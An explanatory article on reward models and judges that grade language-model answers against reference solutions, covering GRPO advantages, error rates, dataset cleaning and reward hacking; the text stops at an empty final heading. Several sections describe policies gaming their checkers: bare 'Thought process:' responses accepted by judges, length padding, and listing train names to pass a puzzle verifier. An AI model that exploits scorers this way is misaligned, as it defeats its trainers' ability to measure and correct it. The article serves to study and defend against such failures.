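# Reward Models That Check Answers Against a Reference Solution, and How They Resist or Fail Against Reward Hacking

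## What it means to check an answer against a reference

A reference-based judge is a language model that grades another language model's answers by comparing them with answers known to be correct. Developers use such judges in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model answers many questions, receives a numerical score for each answer, and learns to score higher. The comparison is often routine, but if the judge wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to keep giving it.

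### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question therefore yields different responses, some better than others, and reinforcement learning uses that variation.

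The model under training is called the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as a loop with three steps. The policy writes responses to a batch of questions, a scorer assigns each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The loop then repeats with the changed policy, often for thousands of batches or more.

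In its simplest form the adjustment for one response is

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(response | question)

Here π(response | question) is the probability that the policy writes this response to this question, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response was than average. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the change is larger when A is further from zero.

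The policy never receives the reference answer. The reference affects training only through the scorer, which outputs a single number per response.

### Three kinds of scorer

Suppose the question is how many subsets a set of 19 elements has. Each element is either in a subset or out of it, so the answer is 2^19, or 524288. The answer key contains "524288", but the policy reasons correctly and ends its response with "2^19". *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) gives this pair as an example of equivalent answers in different formats.

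A **rule-based checker** is a program that extracts part of a response, normalises it, and compares it with the reference under some notion of equivalence (Xin, 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails*). The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available training tool, includes a sample checker that uses the strictest notion, identity. It extracts the contents of the LaTeX box around the final answer and returns 1 if they match the reference character for character and 0 otherwise. If the reference is 524288, the answer "2^19" gets a 0. Storing the reference as a power would not reliably help, because the sample code stops reading at the first closing brace. If the policy writes the exponent in braces, as LaTeX requires for two digits, the program extracts "2^{19" without the last brace, which would not match any properly written reference.

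More forgiving checkers try several comparisons in turn. Xin describes a cascade that tests for identical strings, then for numerical closeness, then for symbolic equality using a computer algebra package. Such a cascade can accept 2^19 if its parser can read the expression. If the parser crashes, the checker returns no verdict, which Xin counts separately from a rejection.

**A learned score without a reference** comes from a model that reads only the question and the response. In the usual version, Lambert explains, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The training assumes that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference between scores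 matters, adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of, say, 3.1 does not mean "correct". A related type of model learns from responses labelled right or wrong and outputs a probability of correctness, but it also scores new responses without a reference answer.

The response ending in 2^19 will probably get a high learned score, since its reasoning is clear, its format is normal, and the notation doesn't lower the score. But the model isn't given the number of subsets, so the score can only reflect what it learned in training about combinatorics or about what good solutions look like.

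**A judge** is a language model that reads all three texts. Its task has the form

V(question, reference, response) → YES or NO

and in the setup that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe, YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. A judge is one kind of generative reward model, the general term for a language model that produces a reward by writing a verdict. It should return YES for 2^19, because the standard is whether the two answers mean the same thing. The question belongs in the input because equivalence can depend on it: Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle in a geometry problem, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Writing a rule for every such case takes a lot of time and expertise, while a language model may already handle many of them.

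A judge may not treat equivalent answers consistently. ByteDance Seed reports that its simpler judge, which gave a verdict without reasoning first, sometimes returned YES and sometimes NO for pairs such as 2^19 and 524288, which are equal.

Now let the policy make a mistake. It leaves out the empty set and ends with 524287. The exact-match checker returns 0, as it should. The learned score may hardly move, because the response is fluent and nearly every line of it is right. The judge has an easier job than the learned scorer, since it can compare two six-digit numbers without knowing how to count subsets. (This is the core of the case for references.)

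The cascade gets this case wrong if its numerical test is too loose. The cascade that Xin examined has a relative tolerance of 10^-4, so it accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. For a reference of 524288, it accepts answers within about 52 in either direction. Such a tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but not for a count.

Finally, suppose the response consists only of the words "Thought process:" and gives no answer. The exact-match checker finds no box, substitutes an empty string, and returns 0, the same reward it gave the correct response ending in 2^19. The learned score is presumably low, though no rule guarantees that. The judge should return NO because there is no answer to compare with the reference, but Zhao and colleagues show that many judges can return YES to this exact text, and some even to a lone colon.

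### From verdicts to advantages

The optimiser needs an advantage for each response, and a verdict of 0 or 1 is not yet an advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, obtains one by sampling several responses to the same question and comparing their rewards. For response i in a group of G responses,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

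where r_i is the reward of that response, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

If the judge accepts two of eight responses, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. An accepted response lies 0.75 above the mean and a rejected one 0.25 below it. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.463. Each accepted response gets 0.75 / 0.463 ≈ +1.62, and each rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.463 ≈ −0.54.

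The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Using the population standard deviation, which divides by 8 instead of 7, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. The signs are the same in every case.

The next table applies the first convention to an invented group of responses to the subset question. The judge makes two mistakes.

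| Response ends in | Correct? | Verdict | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 524288 | yes | YES | +1.62 |
| 2^19 | yes | NO | −0.54 |
| "Thought process:" and no answer | no | YES | +1.62 |
| 524287 | no | NO | −0.54 |
| 2^18 | no | NO | −0.54 |
| 361 | no | NO | −0.54 |
| 38 | no | NO | −0.54 |
| text that breaks off early | no | NO | −0.54 |

The empty response gets the same +1.62 as the correct solution in the first row because the formula depends only on rewards, and both rewards are 1. The correct response ending in 2^19 gets the same −0.54 as the guess of 38. A perfect judge would also have accepted two of these eight responses, so the average reward is 0.25 with or without the mistakes, and monitoring only that average would not reveal them.

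When an empty response and a correct solution have the same advantage, the empty response can get more weight per token, because the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length. With an advantage of +1.62, a correct solution of 600 tokens gets 0.0027 per token, while an empty response of three tokens gets 0.54 per token. Hugging Face's trainer omits this division because it biases training with respect to length.

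The effect of a judging mistake also depends on how many responses the judge accepts, and is largest in groups that should have produced no update. If the policy fails a hard question eight times and the judge correctly rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy isn't updated. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.47. On an easy question where all eight responses are right, if the judge rejects only the one that ends in 2^19, that response gets −2.47.

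### Names for the errors

A **false positive** is a wrong response that the scorer accepts, such as "Thought process:" in the table or 524287 under the loose numerical tolerance. A **false negative** is a correct response that the scorer rejects, such as 2^19 under exact matching.

Each error has a rate, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define both as conditional probabilities. The false-positive rate is the probability of acceptance given that the response is wrong. The table has six wrong responses and the judge accepted one, so the rate is 1/6. The false-negative rate is the probability of rejection given that the response is correct, here 1/2. (Youden's J, which is one minus both rates, combines them into a single number.)

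**Precision** is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and **recall** is the share of correct responses that the scorer accepts. In the table, both are 1/2 because one of the two accepted responses is correct and the judge accepted one of the two correct responses. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, so a checker with 86% recall, a figure from Huang and colleagues, rejects 14% of correct responses.

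Precision is less straightforward because it depends on how often the policy is right. A judge might accept 90% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy gets half of 1,000 responses right, the judge accepts 450 correct responses and 10 wrong ones, a precision of about 98%. On questions so hard that only 10 responses in 1,000 are right, the same judge accepts 9 correct responses and about 20 wrong ones, so its precision falls to about 31% and most of the reward goes to wrong answers.

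All of these terms depend on a standard of correctness, which the reference only approximates. If the answer key mistakenly listed 524287, a judge that compared the answers perfectly would reject every correct response. The designer also has to choose the standard. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right final answer, a response that reaches 524288 through faulty steps is also a false positive, and comparing final answers will not catch it.

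**Reward hacking** means earning reward through errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. A false positive becomes reward hacking only once the policy learns to produce the kind of response that triggers the error, which can happen without any intention on the policy's part. The response "Thought process:" gets an advantage of +1.62 and becomes a little more likely. It then appears more often in later groups, and its probability rises further each time the judge accepts it. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives". If the policy eventually writes nothing else and the judge accepts every copy, the average reward is 1 and all the advantages are zero. The rewards then no longer move the policy in any direction, including back towards solving problems.

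Rule-based checkers can also be hacked. Under the loose tolerance, a policy could learn to estimate and round. The answer 524300 earns full reward because it is only 12 away from the reference, even though it is not the number of subsets. By contrast, a policy that learns to write out 524288 because the checker keeps rejecting 2^19 is not hacking the reward, since it still has to solve the problem.

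## Why a reference should make the reward harder to exploit, and when to use a judge

The argument for giving the scorer a reference has three steps. Without a reference, a learned score can keep rising as responses become longer or more polished, even if they don't become more correct. A reference determines in advance which answers deserve reward, so the judge only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. And if the judge can only return YES or NO, a response earns nothing extra for being slightly more persuasive. Experiments support all three steps to some degree, but they also show where the protection fails.

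### Scores that rise with length

A learned scorer learns to reward whatever distinguished the preferred responses in its training data. If those responses tended to be longer, length raises the score, and the score doesn't show when extra length stops helping. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that high scores usually go along with real quality early in training. Further optimisation then moves the policy towards responses unlike those the scorer learned from, and superficial features dominate the scores of these responses.

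Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured this weakness in language models that graded without a reference. They padded 23 chatbot answers containing numbered lists by having GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserting the rephrased list before the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2, so the bias varies a lot between models.

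A policy can quickly learn to exploit such a bias during training. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for empathetic conversation. In one experiment, the reward came from WorldPM, a model that outputs a single score, which they had fine-tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Within a few training steps, the policy's replies grew to the maximum permitted length, and the reward rose with them. The team traced the problem to the preference data, where the preferred replies were typically longer. WorldPM had picked the preferred reply in 98% of the test pairs, so the failure could not have been predicted from its accuracy on ordinary replies.

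### A fixed target and an easier task

When the answer key gives 524288 for the subset question, the judge only has to compare two numbers, and a good explanation can't make a wrong answer match. Zheng and colleagues tested how much a reference helps by asking GPT-4 to grade two much weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 trials with the ordinary prompt, 6 when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and 3 when it included a reference solution.

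GPT-4 wrote the references in this experiment itself, solving each question before seeing the other models' answers, so the improvement didn't come from new knowledge. Zheng and colleagues give an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but graded wrongly because it was "misled by the provided answers". Those answers can't influence a reference written before GPT-4 sees them. The sample is small, so although chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 14 to 3, it could easily explain the difference between 6 and 3.

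*No Free Labels* (2025) tested how well models grade answers, using 160 business and finance questions with expert-written references and a corrected version of an older benchmark. A model's ability to answer a question significantly affected how well it could grade other models' answers to it. A reference should reduce this dependence but probably doesn't eliminate it, since what the judge learned in training still affects the comparison. If the reference contradicts that training, the judge may favor answers that match its own.

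### A verdict with no slope

The GRPO formula illustrates the third step. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, but a learned scorer gives them 0.70, 0.71, ..., 0.77, with the longest response scoring highest. The mean is 0.735 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.0245, so the longest response gets an advantage of 0.035 / 0.0245 ≈ +1.43. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a trivial difference in score into a strong incentive for length. The advantage would be the same if the scores were spread ten times as widely. Eight verdicts of NO, by contrast, produce no update, so padding is not rewarded unless it changes a verdict.

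Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. They had WorldPM estimate the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. Turning that probability into a yes-or-no reward delayed the hacking, compared with using the probability itself as the reward.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because some kinds of wrong response can still earn more reward on average than others. A judge that samples its verdict at random may accept one kind of wrong response 2% of the time and a slightly different kind 6% of the time. Averaged over thousands of responses, the second kind earns three times as much reward. Even a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text can be fooled on some questions and not on others, so the policy can gradually learn to fool it more often.

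*Echo-N1* also contains a counterexample. Besides empathy, the team wanted to reward replies that sounded human, so they trained a generative reward model to label each reply as human or machine. One version was given only the reply, not the preceding conversation. It gave a yes-or-no reward and was right on about 91% of test cases, but the policy still learned to write natural-sounding replies with no regard for logical consistency. This model had no reference, so a binary reward evidently doesn't prevent hacking on its own.

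### When there is nothing to compare

Comparing a response with a reference is easier than solving the problem only if the response contains an answer. The response "Thought process:" contains none, but a judge asked whether it matches 524288 still has to write YES or NO. A careful reader would treat the missing answer as a failure. A language model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, which here includes a question, a correct answer and what looks like the start of a solution. It is plausible that the judge fills in the rest of the solution, although the false acceptances alone don't establish this mechanism.

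Other responses contain an answer that can't be cleanly compared with the reference. A policy could write "either 524287 or 524288", or it could restate the question as "the number of subsets of a set with 19 elements". The restatement has the same value as the reference, so a strict equivalence check would accept it. To reject it, the judge needs a criterion for what counts as an answer, which the reference doesn't provide. A rule that accepts only a number would reject both responses.

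A reference narrows the judge's task on ordinary responses but helps little on unusual ones. Reinforcement learning searches for any response that earns reward, including unusual ones, and policies have found such responses in actual training runs.

### What the laboratories reported

Zheng and colleagues used references to evaluate finished chatbots. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar comparison to produce training rewards, as described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used rules where it could. For certain mathematics problems, the policy had to put its answer in a box so that a rule could check it, and test cases checked its programs. For questions with free-form answers, a reward model had to "determine whether the response matches the expected ground-truth". DeepSeek built this model from an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on data that included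 each reward and the reasoning behind it. The stated purpose was to make the reward model more reliable and reduce the risk of reward hacking in specific tasks.

A month later the same company was more cautious in its report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It said it had used no neural reward model for the first version, R1-Zero, because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". The remark doesn't distinguish reward models that see a reference from those that don't, so it is only indirect evidence against a judge.

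DeepSeek could avoid a judge partly because it chose questions whose answers could be checked by rules. The R1 training data had 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. At a later stage, it did use a judge to select examples for supervised training. It gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference and the response for some questions, and kept only the responses that passed. A judge is safer at this stage because a false positive adds one bad example to a fixed collection, and the policy doesn't get thousands of further attempts to exploit the same weakness.

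The Chinese company Moonshot AI took the other course in the same month. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe two reward models for mathematics, both of which read the reference answer. The simpler one produced a score directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. In manual spot checks the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%, and the team used the second for training. (ByteDance also built a judge that reasons first.)

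Both models had the reference, but the simpler one still got about one case in six wrong, so having the right answer in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will compare answers correctly. The 98.5% is harder to interpret because it combines false positives with false negatives, and a spot check on typical responses can't rule out a rare kind of response that the judge always wrongly accepts.

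To avoid reward hacking, Du and colleagues also removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, along with questions whose answers were easy to guess. A guess that matches the reference earns full reward whether a rule or a perfect judge grades it. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a random choice would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

### A delay of a thousand samples

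None of these reports compares training with and without a reference while keeping the scorer the same, but Zhang and colleagues did so with WorldPM. One run used WorldPM's raw score for the reply as the reward, and the other used the estimated probability that the reply was better than a fixed, high-quality reference reply. Without the reference, reward and length shot up after about 3,000 samples. With it, the reward grew more smoothly at first, but the same hacking appeared after about 4,000.

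There may be a simple mathematical reason. If s(y) is the score of the policy's reply and s(r) is the score of the reference reply, the preference formula from the previous section gives

reward = σ(s(y) − s(r))

For any one conversation, s(r) is constant, and σ is an increasing function, so a reply with a higher raw score also gets a higher probability. If the team used this formula, the reference didn't change the ranking of the replies, and a longer reply that WorldPM overrated was still overrated. The reference changed only the gaps between their rewards. A reply that scores 4 above the reference gets 0.982 and one that scores 6 above gets 0.998, so adding length brings smaller and smaller gains. This should slow the policy's move toward longer replies without changing where it ends up.

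This makes the experiment a poor guide to reference-based judging in mathematics. Its reference was a good reply that many different replies could beat. A judge checking 524287 against 524288 reads both texts, and its verdict can reverse a ranking based on style. The delay of 1,000 samples isn't a reliable estimate of the benefit in mathematics.

The same team's generative reward model, which also compared each reply with a reference, did better. Its reward rose steadily, with no sudden jump in reply length. It was less accurate than WorldPM on the test pairs, at 93.3% against 98%, which suggests that accuracy on a test set and resistance to hacking are different properties. But the team combined this model with the reward for sounding human, which may also have discouraged padded replies, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to how the model used the reference.

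### The case against rules alone

The usual reason for replacing rules with judges, despite the judges' uncertainty, is that rules reject too many correct responses. Xin's audit of September 2026 shows how many they reject and why.

Xin audited four checkers without needing anyone to label responses. The audit applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and produced 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations can't change the mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or writing 1/3 as 12/36, so any rejection of the rewritten answer is a certain false negative. Accepting an answer whose meaning was changed, for example by adding one to a number, is likewise a certain false positive. Xin counted a rejection as a failure only if the checker was supposed to handle that kind of input.

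| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

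The two settings of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for checking mathematical answers, disagreed on about half of the equivalent pairs. The default setting accepted 1/2 in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. The cascade returned no verdict on the 12.7% of equivalent rewrites it couldn't parse, and it rejected none of the rest.

These percentages don't measure the error rates that a policy would meet in training, because real responses don't contain each kind of rewrite equally often and Xin ran no training. The totals also overstate the case for judges, because a developer can fix most of the Math-Verify failures without a judge by removing stray spaces and final periods before the comparison. The failures that remain are a better argument for using one. For example, the default setting rejected 37.5% of equivalent rewrites of sets, and a string comparison can't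 recognize that two differently worded phrases mean the same thing, even after trimming.

Rule-based checkers can also be exploited, even when they apply their test perfectly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker runs the proposed rule and tests whether it gives every train the right label.

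Some models simply listed the eastbound trains by name. The list reproduces all the labels, so it passes, but it contains no general rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, and a list of names fails. Over 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and more than 80 at the high one. Models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers produced none. (For OpenAI's models, the division into trained and untrained is partly presumption.)

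The stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames everything. With the original checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

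The first checker tested something slightly different from the task, and a better rule fixed this without a judge. A judge might even have done worse on some of the answers. GPT-5 once wrote a long "rule" stating that a train is eastbound if it has any car from a list of specific cars, each given by name. This looks like a proper rule, and a judge that went by appearance could well accept it.

### Choosing a scorer

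The choice between a rule and a judge depends mainly on whether the prompt can require every correct answer in the dataset to take one form. If it can, a rule's false negatives are mostly harmless, because the policy can learn the required form and still has to solve the problem. Otherwise, the developer needs a judge, because a rule would reject correct answers that the policy has no reliable way to reformat.

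| Kind of answer | Scorer | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole number | rule, with exact comparison after cleaning | tolerances that accept nearby numbers |
| Multiple-choice letter | rule | correct guesses |
| Computer program | test cases | programs that pass the tests without doing the task |
| Expression, set, or quantity with a unit | rule if its parser covers the notation, otherwise a judge | equivalent forms that the rule rejects |
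| Name, short phrase or one-sentence explanation | judge | responses with no answer, or with several |
| Proof | not a comparison of final answers | a convincing argument with a false step |
| Essay, advice or sympathetic reply | no single correct reference | length and style |

Many datasets mix these kinds, so the developer should choose between a rule and a judge for each question rather than once for the whole dataset. Some systems run a rule first and call a judge only when the rule rejects the answer. This saves computation and recovers correct answers that the rule wrongly rejects, such as 2^19, but it also sends the judge every wrong or empty answer that the rule rejects. The combined system therefore has all the rule's false positives plus any the judge adds. If responses must contain a final answer, a short program can give a score of 0 to those without one before the judge sees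 them.

Proofs and essays lack a usable reference. A proof can be right or wrong, but its last line is usually the statement the question asked for, so comparing last lines doesn't show whether the proof is correct. For an essay, a reference can only be an example of a good response. For open-ended questions like this, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback because writing fixed checks was impractical.

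A reference may still help when it is only an example of a good response. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes models that improved themselves on open-ended tasks, using a language model to evaluate their responses. Giving the evaluator a reference response raised results by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chatbot quality, compared with the same method without references. However, language models also score both benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from a style that such models rate highly.

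## Preparing the questions and reference answers

Any error in a reference answer carries over into the judge's grading, so developers check and rewrite their questions and references before training. In *Seed1.5-Thinking*, ByteDance reports that it started with several hundred thousand competition-level problems, more than 80% of them in mathematics and the rest in physics and chemistry, and ended with 100,000.

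### One question, step by step

Suppose the source material contains this invented question:

> A bag holds 4 red balls and 6 blue balls. Someone draws two balls without replacement. What is the probability that both have the same color? (A) 1/3 (B) 7/15 (C) 13/25 (D) 8/15

The answer key gives C, which is wrong. There are 45 possible pairs, of which 6 are both red and 15 are both blue, so the probability is 21/45 = 7/15. The key's 13/25 would be right if the first ball went back into the bag.

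ByteDance first removes questions with incomplete statements, inconsistent notation or unclear requirements. This question passes, but without the words "without replacement" it should fail, because 7/15 and 13/25 would both be defensible answers. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure, which used a language model for this step and also removed questions that refer to images.

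The next filter removes questions that are too easy. ByteDance's Doubao-Pro 1.5 answers each question several times, and the team drops the question if every answer matches the key, since equal rewards produce no update. This filter probably raises the share of wrong keys, because an easy question with a wrong key looks hard when correct answers don't match the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the filter removes 80% of the questions with correct keys but none with wrong keys. Then 50 of the remaining 240 keys are wrong, up from 5% to 21%.

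To find these errors, ByteDance has stronger reasoning models answer each question several times. If their answers agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference is suspect and a human expert checks it. For the ball question, seven of eight responses might give 7/15, and the expert would change the key to B. The team also suspects a reference when the models reach a different answer after very little reasoning, presumably because models rarely get a question wrong when they need only a few lines to answer it.

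Finally, the team turns multiple-choice questions into short-answer or fill-in-the-blank questions and, where possible, changes mathematics problems so that the answer is an integer. For the ball question, the team removes the options and adds an instruction common in competitions: "Write the probability as m/n in lowest terms and give m + n." The reference answer becomes 22, which is trivial to check, but a response that reaches 21/45 and doesn't reduce it will give 66 and receive no reward.

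### When models contradict the key

Human checking is expensive, and other developers have automated the decision. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes sampling 16 responses per question and removing the question if most of them shared an answer that contradicted the reference. Ji and colleagues compared each reference with DeepSeek-R1's most frequent answer. When the two differed, they consulted a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and replaced the reference with DeepSeek-R1's answer if o4-mini agreed with it. Mistral's method would probably remove the ball question, while Ji and colleagues' method would probably correct its reference.

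A weaker test might miss the wrong key. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) kept a question, in most cases, if at least one response from either of two Llama models matched the reference. The smaller model usually had 64 attempts, and a single attempt that wrongly assumed the first ball was put back would be enough to keep 13/25 as the key. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong reference can survive because it matches a common mistake. Their test is better at finding unsolvable questions than wrong reference answers.

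Relying on the majority is risky because models can agree on a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models supplied their own reference answers by majority vote. The majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73% of the harder AIME 2024. The strongest models should do much better, but when they share a mistake, automatic replacement adds it to the answer key.

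Even so, the original answer key isn't always the better filter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that rejecting generated solutions that disagreed with answers extracted from the source documents reduced performance, while filtering by majority answer helped. Those worked solutions were used to train a base model, not for reinforcement learning.

### What wrong references do to training

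Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong reference answers harm training. They started with a dataset in which earlier researchers had deliberately replaced the references with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Those researchers had reported that training on this data reduced accuracy surprisingly little. But when Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the replacement answers, 8 were correct.

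Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find for each question, and the Math-Verify library and a GPT-5 judge compared the labels with these lists. Zhu and Kang inspected samples by hand and revised the judge's instructions until a fresh sample of 100 showed no errors. They excluded 16.4% of the labels as correct, leaving 12,769 questions with false references. Some of the excluded questions had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one. In other cases, the original checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the answer.

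Next they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of clean and false references, with a rule-based checker providing the reward. With 10% false references, the model ended 1.5 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. The gap grew steadily with the share of false references and reached 9.8 points at 100%, where the model did no better than one rewarded for every response that contained a boxed answer. With 50% false references, Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one that corrects for noise and was given the true error rate. All five produced accuracy 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same data.

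The training reward did not reveal the problem. It averaged 149% higher on the false references than on the clean ones, because the false references were the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat. On the ball question, for example, if six of eight responses give the correct answer of 7/15 and two give the wrong answer of 13/25, the uncorrected key gives the two wrong responses an advantage of +1.62 and the six correct ones −0.54.

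A misprint such as 7/51 should do less harm, since probably no response would match it and the policy wouldn't change. But when Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the model's starting level, presumably because only responses that matched by chance earned reward.

Errors in real answer keys may differ from the policy's own mistakes, so a second experiment used human errors. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62%. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This second experiment is the stronger evidence for checking references, although BIRD's error rate is unusually high. Neither experiment used a judge, which might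 sometimes accept a correct answer despite a wrong reference. Policies often tolerate random errors in the reward itself better than errors in the references.

### Answers the policy can guess

A correct reference gives a poor signal if the policy can match it by luck. If eight responses each choose one of four options at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. Nearly every such group therefore produces an update that doesn't reflect reasoning.

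Deleting all multiple-choice questions discards many that could be used in another form. Albalak and colleagues found about 117,000 of them in their sources and used a large Llama model to rewrite them. The model extracted the key information, wrote a version without options, checked that nothing essential had changed, and verified the result. After further filters, including one for questions that no model could solve, 47,010 remained. Some questions, such as "Which of these is closest to the true value?", can't be converted because they make no sense without their options. *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial reasoning, wrote several open-ended questions from the different options of a single multiple-choice question.

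Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue for keeping the options, because rewriting can change a question's meaning and because flawed reasoning can lead to a well-chosen wrong option, such as 13/25 in the ball question. To test this, they cut questions with up to ten options down to two, the correct answer and one wrong one, and trained Qwen2-7B on them. On ten-option questions, the model scored 47.0% after training with the most tempting wrong option and 39.9% after training with the least tempting. Training with ten options gave 50.1%. Tempting options help, but the test was also multiple choice, so these scores don't show that the format teaches reasoning better than open questions do.

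Short answers can also be guessable. "Yes" is right for about half of yes-or-no questions, and small integers or numbers from the question are natural guesses. ByteDance excluded answers that appear in the question from BeyondAIME, its mathematics benchmark. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers encourages models to try candidates until one fits, because a successful search gets the same reward as a derivation. No training experiment has yet tested this conjecture.

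### Easy checking or broader questions

Integers are the easiest references to check. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, keeps only questions with integer answers, which avoids the problems of multiple valid answers and of lists given in a different order. A training set built this way would leave out much of what a model could learn. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects did. Rewriting can give some of the remaining questions an integer answer, but not questions such as why a drug is unsafe in pregnancy.

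Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, kept the broader questions. They collected about 230,000 questions from the web, in subjects from physics to finance, and compared training on all of them with training on only the mathematics questions. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the full set raised the score on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test in many subjects, from 35.6% to 39.5%, and the average score on mathematics tests from 48.6% to 53.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model also gained on SuperGPQA but lost 0.6 points in mathematics.

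A broad dataset increases dependence on the judge. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a small judge that the team had trained accepted 78.7%. The comparison favors the small judge, which was trained on Gemini's verdicts. It also includes only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can't show how often the small judge accepts wrong ones. Those false positives matter more with a broad dataset, because a rule-based checker can no longer grade most of the questions.

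A reasonable compromise is to convert only those questions whose new version requires the same reasoning, and to leave the rest to a judge. (References that are whole solutions need different treatment.)

### Several forms, units and parts

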